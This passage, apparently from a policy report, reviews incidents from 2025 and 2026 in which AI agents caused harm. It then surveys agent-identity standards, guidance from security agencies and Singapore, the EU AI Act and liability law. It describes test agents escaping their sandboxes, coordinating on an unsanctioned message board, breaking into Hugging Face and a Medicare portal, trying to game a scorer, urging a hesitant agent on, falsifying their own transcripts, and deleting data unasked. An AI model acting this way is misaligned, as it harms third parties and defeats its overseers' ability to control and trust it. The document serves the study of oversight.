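In all three cases, the damage fell mainly on the organisation or person using the agent. PocketOS's customers suffered as well, but they had chosen to deal with the firm. In a small Australian case in August 2026, the person harmed had nothing to do with the agent.

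*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC News story about a man named Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his AI agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent treated the question as a task and, to find out what it could do, removed the person in first place. It then told Andrew that he was now third.

Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, but it could not. Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reports that he then alerted the gym. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a notice published the day after the ABC story of 10 August, says he had not explicitly approved the removal.

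The harm was trivial, and the gym could presumably have repaired it, but only because Andrew spoke up. He knew what had happened from the agent's report. The customer who lost the place had no log to read and no reason to suspect that software was involved, and the gym would have seen an ordinary cancellation. Requiring Andrew's approval beforehand would have worked well, since he had only one decision to make and was in no hurry.

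### Hugging Face: six weeks of warnings

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could break into computer systems. It ran the 898 tasks of the ExploitGym test in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in these tests escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

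The minute-by-minute chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how many chances the company had to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in an internal service meant only for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of its teams noticed some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have. The leaders who handled the later alerts never learned how significant that observation was.

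On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service and it went down.

This time OpenAI opened a security incident. Its responders found the intrusion, took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, including one that many test runs had shared. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

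The repair on 5 and 6 July was fast and technically competent. But the responders treated the intrusion as a set of faults to fix, so the same models went back to the same tasks. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### A weekend inside another company

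On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with the other agents, which used them to enter Hugging Face under those users' names. By 4:38 a.m. (UTC) on Saturday 11 July, the agents had obtained confidential information from one of its live servers, and by that afternoon they were running commands on its servers. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they went on to gain administrator control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

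Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

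The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026). Many had tasks that nobody could solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to get around, so their effort gained them nothing.

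Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they continued. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Having two copies of the refund agent approve each other's payments would offer similarly little protection.

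Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. Staff cut the attackers' access on Monday 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action came at 2:14 p.m. (UTC), about 58 hours after the agents first obtained confidential information.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it used AI agents to analyse the attack logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands. Their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines.

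The attack was slower than its scale suggests. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is fewer than three a minute on average, though many came in bursts, whereas Knight Capital's router made 1,500 trades a second. A person who was at work and knew about the Hugging Face attack could have followed some of it as it happened. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

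OpenAI's alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Three dates are weak evidence, but agents keep working on weekends, when most staff are off.

### Finding out whose agents they were

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out or who was running that model. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

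At 12:03 p.m. UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual activity in the company's systems. By 2:43 p.m., agents had read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the tests at 5:37 p.m., five and a half hours after the alarm. A response within two hours might have protected the secrets.

The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI realised only then that it was investigating the same incident. It told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's live systems.

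This gives some support to the security version of the actor claim. Each agent used borrowed or shared credentials, so Hugging Face could see what the attackers did but couldn't tell whom to contact. A separate identity for every agent would have helped OpenAI's investigators, but it might not have helped Hugging Face, because agents that log in with other people's credentials don't present their own.

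OpenAI also had trouble listing everything it was running. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it shut down another copy it had missed.

Much of the damage could be repaired. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But the agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and published some private test data. A company can delete only the copies it knows about, so it can't be certain that the information is secret again.

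### The Medicare portal: 84 days to an email

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent had no login, and when the site refused some of its requests, it got past the refusals.

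The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed timeline based on papers that the government released on 23 November. The agent was active in the portal at around four or five in the morning, Australian time, and nobody noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the company reviewed its past agent runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address for security tip-offs.

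Staff checked that inbox, which attracted hoaxes, once a day. They opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to verify the claim on Monday. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Services Australia told the national cyber security centre about the email five days after receiving it, and the Prime Minister's office found out after nine days.

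OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It had no record of the breach for the first 55 days, which was a failure of detection, and then knew about it for 29 days before telling the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That is a reasonable aim, but Services Australia was better placed to check its own website, and the weakness presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it.

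OpenAI later gave up this defence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

The known damage has grown since the announcement. In September, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state sites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The company was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, to search its records for further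 cases.

Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. At the October hearing, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

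### How representative these cases are

The worst break-ins happened in tests, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents in ExploitGym had instructions to attack software and could work for days, and some had impossible tasks. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards.

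The test setting explains less of what happened in the Medicare incident. That agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but its task of looking up spending figures was close to what an office worker might ask for. The Replit, PocketOS and gym incidents involved ordinary customers using commercially available products.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and the institute contained them within about an hour. OpenAI's responses in July were far slower, though testers who expect trouble are more likely to be watching for it. Unlike most incident reports, the institute's figures include the runs in which nothing happened, but a rate from tests like these can't be assumed to hold for agents in a shop or a bank.

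For the attack on Hugging Face, the comparison is rougher. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of them. This doesn't show that most agents are safe, because many of the others may never have found the message board. There is no comparable figure for PocketOS, because nobody has published how many times coding agents with similar access worked for a day and deleted nothing.

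Almost every account comes from someone with a stake in it. OpenAI investigated its own failure, Amazon defended its own product, and Crane and Lemkin were angry customers. Wijk and colleagues provide the nearest thing to an outside check, and they disclose its limits. OpenAI set the period they could study, as Fortune also reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

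They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they say these agents are often unreliable. In at least 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The detected falsifications were small and easy to notice, and the agents did not manage to edit the original source of the transcripts. An investigator still can't treat an agent's record of its own conduct as neutral, just as Lemkin couldn't rely on what Replit's agent told him about his data.

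These cases also overstate how slowly organisations generally respond. An employee who stops a faulty agent after two minutes has little reason to publish a report, and newspapers have no reason to ask for one. The Medicare breach shows the opposite bias, since some failures go unreported only because nobody has found them. It is hard to say whether quickly stopped failures or undiscovered ones are more common.

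### Seconds of speed or weeks of delay

One way to compare the effects of the agent's speed and the organisation's response time is to ask what would have changed if the agent had been ten times slower or the organisation had responded ten times faster.

In these three cases, narrower access or prior approval could have prevented the harm, but a slower agent or a faster reaction would not have. If the agent at PocketOS had taken 90 seconds to delete the database instead of nine, still nobody would have been watching, though quicker help from Railway could have shortened the 30 hours of disruption. The gym customer would have lost the place even if the agent had acted more slowly. Lemkin's data was already gone when he found out, and recovery depended on a rollback that the agent had told him would fail.

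The agents' speed did matter to Hugging Face. If they had worked at a tenth of the pace, then by the time staff cut their access on Monday they would have got only as far as they did in about the first six hours of the real attack, assuming the alarm had gone off just as soon. Six hours into the real attack, they had stolen some credentials but had not yet run commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face could not have known about the warnings inside OpenAI, so its only chance was to react quickly over a weekend.

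OpenAI had much more time. If the staff on call had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped, the agents would have been offline two weeks before they broke in. Here the weeks of delay mattered far more than the agents' speed, and most of that delay came after somebody had seen a warning. But on 19 July, a few hours probably decided whether the agents could read OpenAI's secrets.

Delay mattered most in the Medicare case, though it affected the agency's chance to respond more than it affected the damage. The agent would still have gone unnoticed if it had taken ten hours to get through the portal instead of about one. If OpenAI had worked ten times faster, however, it would have told Services Australia in about eight days. The same comparison isn't possible for Amazon's outage, because its 13 hours can't be divided by cause.

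| Case | Harm began | Who noticed | Agent stopped | Disclosed | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | By 18 July 2025 | Lemkin, by 18 July | Deletion already complete | 18 July, by Lemkin | Data recovered |
| AWS and Kiro | Mid-December 2025 | — | Service back after 13 hours | 2026, by the Financial Times | Service restored |
| PocketOS | 24 or 25 April 2026 | The firm | Deletion complete in nine seconds | By 28 April, by Crane | Business running after about 30 hours, data eventually recovered |
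| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | — | — | 30 July, by Anthropic | — |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | Nobody intervened | Agency emailed 10 September, public told later that month | The agent had already seen the non-public data |
| OpenAI's own systems | 26 June 2026 | Monitoring alarm, 27 June | Service offline 5 July, tests resumed 7 July, stopped again from 19 July | By early August, by OpenAI | Systems rebuilt, credentials replaced |
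| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 13 July, after about 58 hours | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Servers rebuilt and credentials replaced, but copied code can't be made secret again |
| Gym booking | By 10 August 2026 | Andrew, from the agent's message | Removal already complete | 10 August, by ABC News | The agent could not restore the place |

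## Agent identities, official guidance and legal duties

In several of the 2025 and 2026 incidents, agents acted under someone else's login or found a token that allowed more than its owner realised. Security agencies and standards bodies now advise organisations to give each agent its own identity. This advice is voluntary, and the main binding law on human oversight of AI does not yet apply.

### How a separate identity works

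Before the kitchenware retailer's refund agent handles any cases, the security team enters it in a central register, with its purpose, its permissions and the name of the head of returns, who is responsible for it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends issuing every agent identity from one such system. The firm can then spot agents that nobody approved and remove those it no longer needs.

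When a copy of the agent starts, it has to prove what it is, preferably without a password stored in its files. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Software on the server checks which program is running and issues it a credential, which might expire after an hour.

That credential identifies the program making a request but does not authorise it to make payments. To pay, the agent also needs a delegation token like the one described earlier, which a separate service issues when Dana passes the agent a case. Under IMDA's guidance, Dana should not be able to give the agent more authority than she has. The record should also show when the agent acts without Dana, as it does at night.

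Many tokens work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key that the agent keeps. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The payment system checks the token before each payment because checking only once, when the agent starts, is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions from start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker uses those permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

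The payment system, not the agent, then writes the log entry. If something goes wrong, the on-call employee disables the agent in the register. How much money this saves depends on the tokens. Suppose the five copies are paying 30 wrong refunds a minute, at $40 each, with no hourly limit.

- If each copy holds a general payment token with ten minutes left, and the payment system doesn't consult the register, the copies can pay out another $12,000 after she disables them.
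- If each copy holds one token, for one order of up to $200, they can pay out at most another $1,000.
- If the payment system consults the register before every payment, they can pay nothing more, but a fault in the register will stop genuine refunds as well.

### Where the chain breaks

An agent that uses a shared key has no separate identity. Sub-agents cause a less obvious problem. If the refund agent passes its own token to the sub-agent that reads photographs, the sub-agent can also issue refunds, and the log will attribute its actions to the refund agent. The sub-agent needs its own identity and a new token with narrower permissions.

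IMDA says current systems struggle when agents start further agents, or when one agent serves several people with different permissions. The internet standard RFC 8693 partly helps by letting a token list every agent in a chain, but the system that receives the token must base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens", which would carry the original limits through the whole chain.

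The retailer has least control over agents that belong to its customers. If a customer's personal agent logs in with the customer's password, the retailer may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure way of giving access is also easy.

### What an identity leaves out

A separate identity lets the retailer attribute each payment, limit what the agent can reach and revoke its access without affecting anyone else. It does not improve the agent's judgement about refunds, and all 240 wrong payments in the earlier example could have carried valid tokens. A token check would also not detect that the agent had marked an item as returned and then refunded it, if it had permission to do both. Even a log that correctly identifies who took each action does not ensure that someone is monitoring the agent at one in the morning.

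One of IMDA's case studies shows what a well-designed credential can and cannot prevent. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. But the credential would not stop the agent from accepting a false expense claim below the limit.

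An agent may also use its permissions on behalf of someone who does not have them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install one and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes the logs. IMDA's rule about Dana would prevent this if the system checked the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

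### The NIST project

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how firms could build such a system from existing standards and products on the market. Many of the paper's questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how an agent might convey what it intends to do, and how to keep a log that nobody can secretly alter.

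The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security agents and software developers' agents. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help with the retailer's refund agent but not with its customers' agents. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on working examples in NIST's laboratories.

Comments closed on 2 April, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. Two of the paper's four authors drew on them for the NIST post on agent identity, which Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates to 27 August. In mid-November, the project's web page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which has replaced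 "AI" on much of the page.) The centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but the demonstration was still at the planning stage nine months after the concept paper.

According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security largely agree on the need for unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. They include Okta, which sells identity software, and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names and proposes tying agents' names to domains. The companies may well be right, but they are also likely suppliers of the measures they favour.

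### Six agencies recommend low-risk tasks only

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners issued on 1 May 2026, sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

| Risk | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
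| Design and configuration | The firm sets the agent up insecurely | An attacker moves from one agent to the next because nothing separates them |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning and handing over tasks until the system runs short of resources |
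| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

The agencies want each agent to hold its own cryptographic keys and prove its identity before every sensitive action. Credentials should expire when the job is done. Agents should not be able to change the logs, and any request to delete a log should require a person's approval.

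Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether the firm could use a simpler tool or drop the task. It is hard to say whether the refund agent would qualify. Each refund is small and the retailer can usually reclaim it, but the five copies could lose $42,000 in 35 minutes. The guidance sets no threshold, and a firm that looks only at single actions will probably call too much of its work low-risk.

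The agencies don't entirely keep to their own limit, since they also advise on "high stakes actions". They say these should require both agreement between several agents and a person's approval. For moderate stakes, they consider approval by several agents enough. This is the weakest part of the guidance, because it doesn't require the agents to use different models or information.

### Singapore leaves more to the firm

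Singapore launched its framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for firms deploying agents. The current version, from May and June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

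The two documents agree on most controls. Both recommend separate identities, least privilege, gradual deployment and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Both recommend software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt. But IMDA doesn't restrict agents to low-risk tasks. It asks each organisation to weigh how bad an error would be, how easily someone could reverse it and how much freedom the agent has, and then to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

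The case study of Dayos, an automation company, illustrates this. Its agent handles the easiest 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not work on the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. This is a sensible way to use limited human attention, but the sorting needs care. Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. But an attacker who obtained a reset could read confidential files before anyone reversed it.

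IMDA pays more attention than the six agencies to whether human reviewers actually check agents' work. It suggests recording how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take. Very quick decisions, or almost no rejections, may mean reviewers are approving actions without checking them. A low rejection rate could also mean the agent makes few mistakes, so the retailer would still need to test whether Dana catches known errors.

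Not every company in the framework follows its general advice. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents across almost all its work and designed the system to have as much information as possible, which is close to the opposite of least privilege. Its one agent that talks to outsiders sees incoming messages only after employees have read them. That may be safe while few people write to it, but at a retailer with 1,200 requests a day, the backlog of messages awaiting review would soon become a problem.

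### How well tested are the measures?

Ordinary software has used standards for tokens and logins for years, and a firm can easily test whether its payment system refuses an expired token. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the software blocks them. It is much harder to test whether all the controls together will contain an agent that keeps trying other ways around them.

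The six agencies admit that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing security evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions. They say these weaknesses make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their list of controls therefore rests mainly on experience with other software and on expert judgement.

IMDA's case studies are evidence that companies can build these controls, but the companies describe their own systems and mostly report benefits. Dayos says its agent replaced an older ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study doesn't include the number of requests the agent got wrong. NIST's laboratory examples would be more useful if they included attempts to break the controls and NIST published the failures.

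Past incidents offer a rough check. The table gives judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with different controls.

| Incident | Would a separate identity have prevented the harm? | What would more probably have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, the platform itself gave the agent access to the live data | Keeping the agent out of the live database |
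| PocketOS | Not by itself, because the agent could still have used the token it found | A token that could not delete data, or that worked only for its proper holder |
| AWS and Kiro | Possibly, if Kiro's account had allowed less than the engineer's | Approval from a second person |
| Gym booking | No | Asking Andrew first, or a booking system that let members cancel only their own places |
| Hugging Face | No, the agents used other people's tokens | Tokens tied to their holders' keys, or an end to OpenAI's tests after the alarm of 27 June |
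| Medicare portal | No, the agent had no login | Stronger access checks on the site, and a deadline for telling its owner |

A separate identity alone might have prevented one of the six. Limits on access would have helped more, but they can require a separate identity. Amazon could not give Kiro narrower permissions than an engineer's while Kiro was using that engineer's permissions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

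The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, for decisions about loans and public benefits, and for the safety of certain products.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, override its output and stop it with a button or similar control. Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide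 annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

The Act does not require prior approval of every action or a particular reaction time. A firm might give a trained employee a working stop button, and the employee might still take 35 minutes to press it. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was effective oversight.

These duties were due to take effect from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were late. The rollout gap therefore exists in law as well as in firms, because companies can deploy these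 agents before the oversight duties start.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include refunds for kitchenware. A similar agent that screened job applicants for the retailer would be high-risk. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, already keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, although Singapore's framework doesn't oblige it to.

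Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already restricts decisions that software alone makes about people, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Refusing a $50 refund would rarely have a significant enough effect, but refusing a loan could.

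### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the refund agent, which is allowed to pay up to $200, promises a customer $500 in writing. The payment system blocks the payment, but the customer has already received the promise and had no way of knowing about the $200 limit.

The retailer may well have to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also suggests that a firm can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software tells customers. The retailer would have a much better defence if the customer knew the offer was a mistake, or had tricked the agent into making it.

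If an agent injures a stranger or damages their business, there may be no contract, and the victim usually has to show that somebody was careless. Official guidance could matter even though it is voluntary, because a court might ask why the retailer let five agents share a key when several governments had advised against it.

The common claim that no jurisdiction has a specific liability regime for AI agents seems correct if it means a complete set of rules on who pays for an agent's actions. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. California, however, has a narrower rule. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

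The EU has also revised its product liability rules to treat software as a product. Member states must apply them to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defect can then claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. These rules would not have helped PocketOS, because they don't cover companies' losses or data used for professional purposes.

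A firm in that position depends on its contracts. IMDA advises settling in advance who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and reconsidering the deployment if the supplier leaves gaps. A contract helps only if the parties can establish what happened. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. In the example of the $500 promise, such a log could show whether Dana had asked for an exception or the agent had made one up.

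### Identification and privacy

Someone harmed by an AI agent can't sue the person behind it without knowing who that is. One remedy would be to require every agent to carry an identifier that can be traced to its principal. European trading firms have a similar duty: they must be able to say who is responsible for each algorithm's orders.

The objection is that trading firms are regulated businesses, while a personal agent may look up an illness, write to a divorce lawyer and apply for jobs. If it shows the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records into a detailed account of its owner's life. Criminals would probably use stolen identifiers or none, so the people who lose privacy would mostly be those who obey the rule.

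Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a partial answer in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted institution would give each person one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that a real person is present, or that an agent is acting for one, without giving a name. The cryptography would prevent websites from linking the person's visits to different services, even with the institution's help.

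That would let the retailer limit each person to a few claims without learning who anyone was, even if thousands of personal agents submitted the same claim about a cracked kettle. But the retailer still wouldn't know whom to sue. The institution could keep a sealed record and open it only on a court's order, but it would then hold the information the scheme was meant to protect. People could also lend or sell their credentials, so a fraudster who bought a thousand of them could make claims as a thousand different customers.
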